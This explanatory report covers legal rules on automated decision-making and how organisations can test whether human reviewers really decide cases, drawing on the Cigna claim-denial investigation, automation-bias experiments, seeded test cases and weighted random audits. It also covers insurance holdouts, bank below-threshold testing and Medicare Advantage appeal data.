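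Britain used to ban automating significant decisions, with some exceptions, and now allows it with safeguards. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the UK's version of Article 22, and the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. An organisation can now automate most decisions that significantly affect people if it tells them and lets them comment, request human intervention and contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

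This means that many human reviews happen only if the person affected contests the decision. If software wrongly refuses 1,000 people and one in 20 contests the decision, 950 wrong refusals stand.

Under the UK act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". According to a legal commentary published by Chambers, the person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A recruiter who looks at a rejection only after the applicant has received it has therefore not taken part in the decision.

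Some employers probably fail this test without knowing it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, looked at how more than 30 employers used automated recruitment tools. It found that they often relied on the tools without effective human oversight, according to A&O Shearman. The ICO (2026) published a draft update to its guidance in March, partly, it says, because practice on meaningful human involvement is uneven.

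California's rule for health insurers is narrower and stricter. Since January 2025, an insurer's software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed doctor, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision. In effect, an insurer may automate a medical-necessity decision only when the decision is to approve care.

The PACT Act, a 2022 American law on veterans' benefits, required the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) to write a plan for modernising its claims software and to explain how the plan would follow certain principles. These included that automation "should not be end-to-end" and that staff should continue making the decisions to approve claims and grant benefits.

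The VA's software for survivors' benefits does nearly the opposite, because it grants some claims without a person and leaves the rest to staff. VA OIG found that neither the plan the department sent to Congress in 2023 nor the 2024 supplement disclosed this. The principle is weaker than the other rules here because the act required the department to describe how it would apply the principle but did not directly ban automated grants.

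| Rule | What triggers it | What a person must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A legal or similarly significant effect | Take a real part in the decision, unless an exception applies | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| EU AI Act | A use on the high-risk list | Oversee the system | Starts in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| UK act of 2025 | A legal or similarly significant effect | Usually, review the decision if someone asks | In force |
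| California health insurance law | A denial, delay or change based on medical necessity | Make the decision | In force |
| PACT Act principle | A veterans' benefit claim | Decide to approve the claim | A principle for the department's plan |

All five rules depend on the type of decision, and none sets a confidence level below which a person must step in. The AI Act comes closest by requiring that overseers be able to notice when a system behaves unexpectedly.

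A workflow therefore needs both a confidence threshold and a list of decisions reserved for a person. Suppose a lender's software refuses 200 loans a month and is more than 95% confident about 150 of them. If the lender escalates only the other 50, it makes 150 solely automated refusals, and each must fall under one of the exceptions in Article 22. A rule reserving refusals for a person would escalate all 200, but it wouldn't escalate the refrigerator claim in the first section, because the software would approve that claim.

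### Cigna: an average of 1.2 seconds

A signature can formally satisfy a review requirement even if the person who signed didn't review the case. Many American states require a medical review before an insurer refuses a claim as medically unnecessary. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, describes how the American health insurer used software called PxDx to compare each test or treatment with the diagnoses for which it would pay. When they didn't match, the claim went to a company doctor, who could sign denials in batches.

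Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes a claim, the same denials would have taken 15,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 47 doctors. One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. Even if that doctor had spent 160 hours that month on nothing else, each claim would have received less than ten seconds.

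Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, and that it helped pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. The company also said that it paid most of the claims automatically and that the reviews came after treatment, so nobody went without care because of them. These points may all be true, but they don't explain how a doctor could review a denial in about a second, and a patient who has already had the treatment can still receive the bill.

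Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to continue. That ruling decided only which allegations the patients may try to prove, not whether the doctors' reviews were lawful.

Cigna's doctors had little chance to disagree with the software. Reviewers who have time can still make mistakes by trusting a suggestion too much.

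### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough independent checking. Researchers usually study it by knowingly giving people wrong suggestions.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans on a standard scale, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for the first ten scans were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers supplied wrong suggestions for 12 of the other 40.

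| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the correct rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists' review would presumably count as meaningful human involvement under any of the laws above, since they examined each scan and were free to disagree.

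Training people to use AI doesn't seem to stop them from relying too much on its advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a language model. One group received sound advice on every case, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The group given sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for the group given some faulty advice.

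Both experiments contained far more wrong suggestions than a good system would produce. In daily use a reviewer might see one wrong suggestion in 50, and such rare errors would probably be even easier to miss. On the other hand, these participants knew that no patient would suffer if they were wrong.

### When human review improves the result

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Two of the tasks show how much the result can vary:

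| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People did barely better than chance on the hotel reviews, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the AI. They were more accurate than the AI on the birds, and could probably tell which of its answers looked wrong. In the pooled results, combining people and AI also tended to help when people were more accurate and to hurt when the AI was. Before assigning reviewers to a type of case, an organisation could check that they are more accurate than the software by having them decide some past cases without seeing its suggestions.

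Reviewers can also do well because they have information that the software lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania where staff saw a computer-generated risk score for each report. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though departing from it could require a supervisor's approval. Unlike the radiologists, who had only the scan and the suggestion, the hotline staff had also heard what the caller said and could search the family's records.

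### What a reviewer needs

A handoff should therefore give the reviewer something to judge besides the software's conclusion. If the refrigerator claim goes to an employee, a useful handoff would contain the following:

| What the reviewer needs | In the refrigerator claim |
|---|---|
| The original evidence | The claim form, the weather record and the repair invoice itself |
| The reason for escalation | The invoice says that the refrigerator broke down two days before the storm |
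| What the system has already done | It checked the policy and the storm, has paid nothing, and has not contacted the customer |
| Enough time | Ten minutes, and no automatic payment in the meantime |
| Authority to depart from the suggestion | The employee can pay, refuse or call the repair company without asking a manager |

The original evidence matters because a summary can leave out the decisive fact, as happened with the veterans' blood pressure claims. A summary is still a good place to start if each statement links to its source document.

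When the software gives a specific reason for referring a claim, the reviewer knows where to look. "Low confidence" could mean a blurred photograph, a conflict between two documents or an unfamiliar type of claim, and each needs a different check. The reviewer should still check the rest of the claim, because it can contain a second exception that the software missed.

Without a list of completed actions, a reviewer might pay a customer twice or apologise for a refusal that nobody has sent. This list is also what the blocked coding agents described earlier most often left out.

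Reviewers' time and authority depend more on the organisation than on the software. A reviewer with 200 cases a day has about two minutes for each, whatever the handoff contains, and the shortage gets worse when cases arrive faster than people can review them. Reviewers can lack authority even when the screen has a "reject" button. If they must write a justification whenever they depart from the suggestion but can agree with one click, they have a reason to agree.

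The reviewer's decision also needs a record. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a common format for work that people and agents share. In their example, an agent proposes a customer credit above the limit for automatic approval. A reviewer changes the amount and gives "goodwill" as the reason. The new amount exceeds a second limit, so the reviewer brings in another reviewer. The log keeps the agent's draft, the exact change, the reason and the final action, so an auditor can replay the case.

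The format also distinguishes a deliberate "I should not decide this" from silence or a timeout, whereas many systems record them all the same way. The protocol is still a draft, and Shahid and colleagues work for a company that develops it. They give good reasons for each field but report no trial showing that reviewers who use the format make better decisions.

### Should the reviewer see the suggestion first?

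A reviewer who sees the system's suggestion to refuse at the top of the screen may look mainly for reasons to refuse. The alternative is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the suggestion. This takes longer, and the evidence that it leads to better decisions is mixed.

Fogliato and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays, with the AI's answer shown either from the start or only after they had recorded a provisional answer. Those who had to answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, so answering first is not simply a cure for automation bias. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Committing to an answer seems to have made them more attached to it.

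A larger trial found little difference between the two orders. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to diagnose written cases with ordinary reference tools or with a language model that gave its opinion before or after they gave theirs. Average scores were 85% when the model went first, 82% when the clinician went first, and 75% with ordinary tools. The 3-point gap between the two orders could easily be due to chance.

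Whether the clinician or the model went first, the model also compared the two assessments and pointed out where they disagreed, which may have mattered more than the order. The model scored 90% alone, so this trial mostly tested whether clinicians would accept good advice. Independent judgment should be more valuable when the advice is often wrong, which is likely for cases that the software escalated because it was uncertain. In those cases, the suggestion may not be worth showing.

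Asking for an independent answer has another advantage, which is that it makes the suggestion's effect visible. Suppose a reviewer decides 200 cases alone and gets 170 right. After seeing the suggestions, she changes 20 answers:

| Change | Cases |
|---|---|
| From wrong to right | 12 |
| From right to wrong | 8 |

She ends with 174 right, so the suggestions helped slightly overall, but she also abandoned eight correct answers because of them. If she had seen the suggestions before answering, nobody could have measured the gains and losses separately. An organisation that can't collect independent answers on every case could ask for them on one in 20, and on every case where an error would be hard to reverse.

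### Three tests of real review

Time per case is the easiest measure, because most systems already record when a reviewer opens and closes a file. It works best for identifying the worst reviews. Nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds, so an average that low is enough to show that reviewers are not reading the records.

Average review time can also hide hasty reviews. If a reviewer spends five seconds on 90% of cases and ten minutes on the rest, the average is just over a minute. The share of cases closed faster than anyone could read the main document is a more useful measure. Managers should be careful about setting a minimum time, since reviewers can meet it by leaving the file open while they do something else. A record of which documents the reviewer opened is less easily distorted by idle time.

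The next measure is how often reviewers change the outcome. This rate means little without an estimate of what it should be. If the software escalates 500 claims with well-calibrated 80% confidence in its suggestions, about 100 of those suggestions are wrong. If reviewers change only ten outcomes, they have approved at least 90 errors.

Reviewers can be expected to change a much smaller share of the software's decisions when policy sends them every refusal than when they see only doubtful cases, because the software may be right about most refusals. If it is 99% accurate on refusals, careful reviewers would change about one in 100. A low rate of changes is therefore suspicious in a queue of doubtful cases but may be reasonable in a queue of cases that policy reserves for a person. The rate also doesn't show whether the changes were correct.

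The strongest test of whether a person is deciding is to mix cases with known answers into the real ones, as airport security does when it projects images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. An organisation that handles claims could take old files whose correct outcome is certain and attach a wrong suggestion to some of them. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command, described earlier, was a test of this kind.

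Some seeded cases should carry a correct suggestion, because otherwise a reviewer could score perfectly by rejecting everything. Here is how four imaginary reviewers might look after 20 seeded cases of each kind:

| Reviewer | Typical time | Outcomes changed | Wrong suggestions caught | Right suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks through | 4 seconds | 1% | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Reads, then defers | 4 minutes | 2% | 3 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
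| Guesses | 2 minutes | 50% | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Judges carefully | 4 minutes | 18% | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The second reviewer resembles many of the radiologists in the mammography experiment. She would rate as highly as the fourth reviewer on time per case, and only her results on the seeded cases show clearly how rarely she catches an error.

Twenty seeded cases give only a rough estimate. A reviewer who catches all 20 wrong suggestions could still miss as many as 14% of such errors, and would have to catch 59 in a row to give 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. Organisations can reach that number sooner by pooling results across a team. Staff should know that seeded cases exist, and the system must remove each one before it can trigger a payment or a letter. Seeded cases also need to resemble real work. If they are all three years old, reviewers will soon learn to recognise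 them by their date.

If a team catches few of the seeded errors, the organisation should first check whether the reviewers lack time, evidence or authority, since more training will not supply these. Until the organisation fixes the cause, it would be prudent to treat those decisions as automated, both when estimating how many errors get through and when deciding which legal safeguards people are owed.

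## How can an organisation find the exceptions its workflow missed?

Seeded cases test how well reviewers judge the cases that reach them, but exceptions that the software completes by itself never reach a reviewer. If an insurer automatically pays the refrigerator claim, its records will show an ordinary storm claim and a satisfied customer. Nobody will notice the mistake unless someone checks completed claims.

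### Random audits

The simplest check is to pick completed cases at random and have someone decide them again. Suppose software completes 9,000 cases a day, and an auditor checks a random 300 and finds no errors. At 95% confidence, the audit can't rule out an error rate of about 1%, or about 90 wrong decisions a day, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no errors about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

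Dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives a quick estimate of the limit. To bring it down to 0.1%, or nine wrong decisions a day, the auditor would need about 3,000 cases without an error. If the auditor finds three errors in 300 cases, the best estimate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.9%. The precision depends almost entirely on how many cases the auditor checks, so 300 cases give about as good an estimate for 900,000 decisions as for 9,000.

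These figures hold only if the auditor spots every error. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, 300 apparently correct cases are compatible with an error rate of about 1.25%. To limit automation bias, auditors should decide each case before they see the software's answer.

### Checking some cases more than others

A random sample of 300 would include only about three cases from a group that makes up 1% of the total. An organisation can learn more by sampling heavily where it expects errors, such as among rare types of claim and claims that only just cleared the escalation threshold. It must then weight the results, because each audited case represents a different number of completed ones:

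| Type of case | Completed | Audited | Errors found | Cases represented by each audited case | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 900 | 150 | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| Rare types of claim | 100 | 50 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| All others | 8,000 | 100 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 9,000 | 300 | 26 | | 190 |

The auditor found errors in 26 of 300 cases, or 8.7%, which would suggest about 780 errors a day. With the correct weights, the estimate is 190 a day, or 2.1% of cases.

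The estimate depends heavily on the third row, where a single error adds 80 to the total. If the auditor had happened to find no errors there, the estimate would have been 110, and with two it would have been 270. The ordinary group therefore needs a good share of the audit, rather than nearly all of it going to suspicious cases. The ordinary group also contains the cases in which the software was confident and wrong, as it would be with the refrigerator claim.

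VA OIG weighted its audit of survivors' benefits this way, so an improper payment in the group without high blood pressure counted about seven times as much as one in the other group. It estimated 418 improper payments, with a 90% confidence interval of 124 to 713, which is enough to establish that there was a problem but too wide to determine its size.

### Random holdouts in life insurance

An auditor can't find a fact by rereading a file that doesn't contain it. Life insurers face this problem when they let applicants who seem healthy skip the usual blood test and medical examination. To find out what they are missing, many randomly choose some of these applicants and put them through the full process anyway, which is called a random holdout. In a post-issue audit, the insurer instead leaves the quick decision in place and checks the customer's medical records afterwards.

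Seeman and Herzog (2024), in *Accelerated Underwriting*, pooled random holdouts and post-issue audits covering more than 33,000 people in 30 American programmes. In 81% of cases, the fuller check put the person in the same risk class, which determines the price. The errors in the other 19% ranged from small differences in price to accepting people the insurer would have refused, and a few customers had been put in too expensive a class. They estimated that these errors raise expected death claims by 12% based on the holdouts and 15% based on the audits.

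The two methods find different errors. According to Munich Re's *Misclassification reasons driving mortality slippage in accelerated underwriting*, the quick decision matched the holdout result 77% of the time and the post-issue audit result 86% of the time, although the errors found in audits implied the greater cost. Blood tests reveal many small differences, such as raised cholesterol, and are better at identifying smokers. Medical records more often reveal serious illnesses and substance use that the applicant didn't mention.

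A simple count of errors can mislead because some errors cost far more than others. Hu and Kocisak (2026), in *Measuring Mortality Slippage in Accelerated Underwriting*, suggest estimating the cost of each one. In their example, an insurer puts a 35-year-old man in its best non-smoking class instead of the standard one, which adds only $69 to the expected cost of a $250,000 policy. The same mistake would cost far more with an older customer and a larger policy.

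Applicants can also escape a holdout by withdrawing, and in a 2022 survey about 10% did. People who are hiding an illness have the most reason to withdraw. Suppose an insurer selects 1,000 applicants, 100 withdraw, and 45 of the remaining 900 turn out to have a serious undisclosed condition. The measured rate is 5%, but if half of those who withdrew also had such a condition, the true rate is 9.5%. The insurer should report withdrawals alongside the error rate, because leaving them out makes the programme look safer than it is.

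Munich Re's *Random holdouts* recommends choosing holdouts after all the other rules have run, so that the sample contains only people the software would have approved. It suggests several hundred to 1,000 holdouts a year. It also criticises insurers that treat holdouts as an extra safeguard. In 2025, insurers held out about 5% of eligible applications for policies of $500,000 or more, and checking those can't stop errors in the other 95%.

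Holding cases back for human review is a burden on people who expected a quick answer. A benefits office would probably do better to pay first and check a random sample afterwards, as long as it can correct a mistake without leaving a family in debt.

### Below-threshold testing in banks

Banks that monitor transactions for money laundering can also check a sample of those that fell just short of producing an alert, as U.S. Bank did until 2012. This is called below-threshold testing.

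Suppose a bank's software produces an alert when a customer transfers more than $50,000 abroad in a week. Investigators find that 12% of the alerts between $50,000 and $60,000 are suspicious. They then check 200 customers who transferred between $40,000 and $50,000:

| Suspicious cases among the 200 | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 20 (10%) | The threshold is too high, since cases on either side of it are about equally suspicious |
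| 1 (0.5%) | The threshold is probably low enough, unless a missed case is extremely costly |

In the first case, the bank should lower the threshold and test again below the new one. It can stop when the expected benefit of another investigation no longer covers its cost.

*Insights for Design, Implementation and Optimisation of Transaction Monitoring Systems* (2024), from Hong Kong's banking regulator, the HKMA, lists testing above and below the line among the methods banks commonly use. The banks the HKMA examined generally reviewed their systems every 12 to 24 months, and some also reviewed them after a surge in alerts or a product launch. One bank uses a model to close low-risk alerts automatically. Its staff check a sample of the closed alerts, and the bank tracks how many should have stayed open.

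Below-threshold testing is efficient because it samples transactions where missed cases are likely, but it can't find cases further from the threshold. For example, a criminal who sends $5,000 a week through each of 15 accounts is nowhere near the threshold on any of them. A bank also can't apply the error rate just below the threshold to all its other transactions, so it needs a random sample of those as well.

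### Silent running

An organisation can also look for missed exceptions before a new system affects anyone. In silent running, the software processes real cases in the background while people keep deciding them without seeing its output.

Suppose an insurer has its adjusters and its software each decide the same 1,000 claims, and the software would have completed 850 of them alone. The software agrees with the adjusters on 820 of those 850. A senior adjuster reviews the other 30 without knowing which answer came from the software, and concludes that the software was wrong about 18 and the adjusters about 12. The insurer has found 18 errors that the software would have made, or about 2% of the 850. The senior adjuster should also check a sample of the 820, because the software and the adjusters may have made the same mistakes.

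Replaying old cases, as in the CoDoC study, is cheaper, but like silent running it can't show how people will behave once they know that a human may not check their case. The Society of Actuaries (2019) points out that past applicants for life insurance knew they would have to take a medical examination, which gave them a reason to be honest. Once applicants learn that they may not need one, more of them may hide a condition. Claimants could likewise become less careful, or less honest, when they know that no one will read the file.

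The error rate may therefore rise after launch, so it makes sense to audit heavily at first. Seeman and Herzog report that some life insurers check every case during a pilot, then check a smaller share as they gain confidence. New York's rules for banks, published by Justia, include testing of transaction monitoring before and after a system goes live.

HKMA rebuilt banks' detection rules from their written specifications and compared the resulting alerts with those from the live systems. Most of the rules worked as intended. This method is a good way to find programming errors, but if the specification leaves out a type of suspicious transaction, both versions will miss it.

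### Did the software follow its rules, or was the decision right?

The Department of Veterans Affairs regularly checked the quality of its automated decisions on survivors' benefits, but the checks did not always detect the faulty letters and payments. One reason was that staff used a different checklist for automated claims. For ordinary claims, they checked whether the summary of evidence was complete and whether colleagues had researched and decided the claim properly. For automated claims, they mainly checked whether the software had extracted the data correctly and followed its programmed requirements.

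The automated checklist covered whether the software was right to grant the benefit, but it left out much of what the law requires in the letter. If a letter template omits findings in the survivor's favour, the software is following its instructions correctly when it sends a deficient letter. The department also reviewed the software after each update and when it noticed a trend. In the year that VA OIG examined, neither type of review led to a recommendation for improving the automation.

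The Veterans Benefits Administration argued that the two checklists should never be identical, because the ordinary one checks for variation between employees, which doesn't occur in software. This is fair for careless slips, but someone still has to compare at least some of the software's decisions with the law and the evidence. The agency agreed to revise the checklist, and VA OIG recorded the change as complete on 8 July 2026.

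An auditor could make the same mistake with the refrigerator claim by confirming only that the software had checked the policy, the weather and the amount. The auditor would do better to ask first whether the storm spoiled the food, and to look at the software's steps only if it didn't, to find out where the software went wrong.

### What appeals can and can't reveal

Appeals seem to give an organisation a free audit, because the people affected look for the errors. The best data come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older Americans receive their public health insurance. These plans often require the insurer's approval before treatment. People take part in many of the approval decisions, so the data are evidence about appeals, not about the accuracy of software.

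KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that all the insurers combined denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7%, in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of the denials, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

Insurers reversed about 380,000 of the roughly 470,000 denials that were appealed, or about 80%, but that rate may not hold for the denials nobody appealed. From the appeals data alone, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from about 9%, if every unappealed denial was correct, to about 98%, if every one of them was wrong.

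An organisation can find missed exceptions by reviewing a random sample of the cases its workflow handled. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) examined 250 denials from one week in June 2019. It estimated that 13% of the requests denied by 15 of the largest insurers met Medicare's coverage rules and so should probably have been approved. More than 80% of appeals succeeded that year.

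Both figures can be true because people don't appeal at random. Someone is more likely to appeal with a strong case and a doctor willing to help. Suppose 130 of 1,000 denials are wrong, and patients appeal 115:

| | Wrong denials | Correct denials | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 93 | 22 | 115 |
| Not appealed | 37 | 848 | 885 |

If the insurer decides every appeal correctly, 81% of appeals succeed. But of the 885 denials that nobody appealed, only 37, or 4%, are wrong. Applying the 81% rate to those 885 would give an estimate of more than 700 wrong denials.

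The real share could well be higher than 4%. KFF notes that an appeal may succeed because the original request lacked a document, in which case the insurer may have had good reason to deny it. If that explains 43 of the 93 successful appeals, only the other 50 overturned wrong denials. That would leave 80 wrong denials that nobody appealed, or 9% of the 885.

In the newest figures, from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests in 2025 and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. These figures don't show whether decisions got better or worse after 2024, because the new data leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests. Insurers also don't have to publish the number of appeals, so a success rate of 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that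 there were none.

Appeals can help an organisation decide where to look for missed exceptions. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* found that in June 2024, patients appealed 18% of denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities, and insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials. The American Hospital Association reports reversal rates of 36% and 43% for other types of care after a hospital stay. The 95% rate is a good reason to audit a random sample of the nursing facility denials, including those that nobody appealed.

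Appeals also tend to reveal only errors that disadvantage the customer, because customers have little reason to appeal a payment they shouldn't have received. If an organisation automates approvals and leaves refusals to staff, customers will contest almost none of its automatic decisions, so it can't rely on appeals to find missed exceptions.

### Turning findings into changes

Finding errors helps only if someone acts on them. Munich Re reports that some life insurers carry out holdouts without a clear process for using the results to change their rules or models. The right change depends on where the errors are:

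| What the audit finds | What to change |
|---|---|
| Many errors just above the escalation threshold | Raise the threshold for that type of case |
| Confident decisions that ignored an important fact | Add a rule or a source of data, since a higher threshold may not help |
| Errors in a new type of case | Send all such cases to people until there is evidence that the software can handle them |
| Auditors who disagree about the right answer | Settle the policy before changing the software |

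New data can sometimes reduce both missed exceptions and unnecessary escalations. Because audits of issued policies kept revealing undisclosed illnesses, Munich Re tested the effect of checking electronic health records before making an offer. Underwriters reassessed more than 800 past files. With the records, the share of applications that insurers could decide quickly rose from 68% to 79%. The records also showed that some applicants who would have received a quick offer should have been declined (4%) or sent to an underwriter (8%).

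Whatever the change, the organisation should also apply it to completed cases, since the people already affected may be owed money.

Retraining a model is riskier, because most cases with a known correct answer are ones the old system escalated. DataRobot, which sells machine-learning software, shows banks how to train a model on past money-laundering alerts to predict which new ones will lead to a report. This is a reasonable way to rank alerts, but the model wasn't trained on suspicious transactions that never produced an alert, so a bank shouldn't use it to decide which other transactions are safe.

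Suppose an insurer reviews all 1,000 of its large claims and finds that 100 are exceptional. It completes 9,000 small claims automatically, unaware that 180 of them are also exceptional. If the insurer trains a new model on all 10,000 claims and labels every unreviewed claim as routine, the model learns that small claims are never exceptional. It then escalates none of them, so next year's data appear to confirm that small claims are routine.

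Leaving the small claims out of the training data, on the other hand, could lead the model to send thousands of routine small claims to people. A missing receipt may be a strong sign of fraud in a large claim, but in a small one it may usually mean that the customer threw the receipt away. A model that has seen only large claims could treat it as a sign of fraud in both.

A random audit gives the model the evidence it lacks. If the insurer checks 450 of the 9,000 small claims, it can expect to find about nine exceptions. Each audited claim represents 20 small claims, so giving it a weight of 20 in training makes the nine exceptions count as about 180, the estimated total among all small claims. Nine examples are too few for the model to learn much about what exceptions have in common, so the insurer may need to collect audits for several months before retraining.

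The reviewers' answers must also be correct, as with alert filters that learn from past overrides. The insurer should keep some of the audited claims out of training and use them to test the new model. It should continue the random audits after the change, because the new model will probably miss different exceptions.
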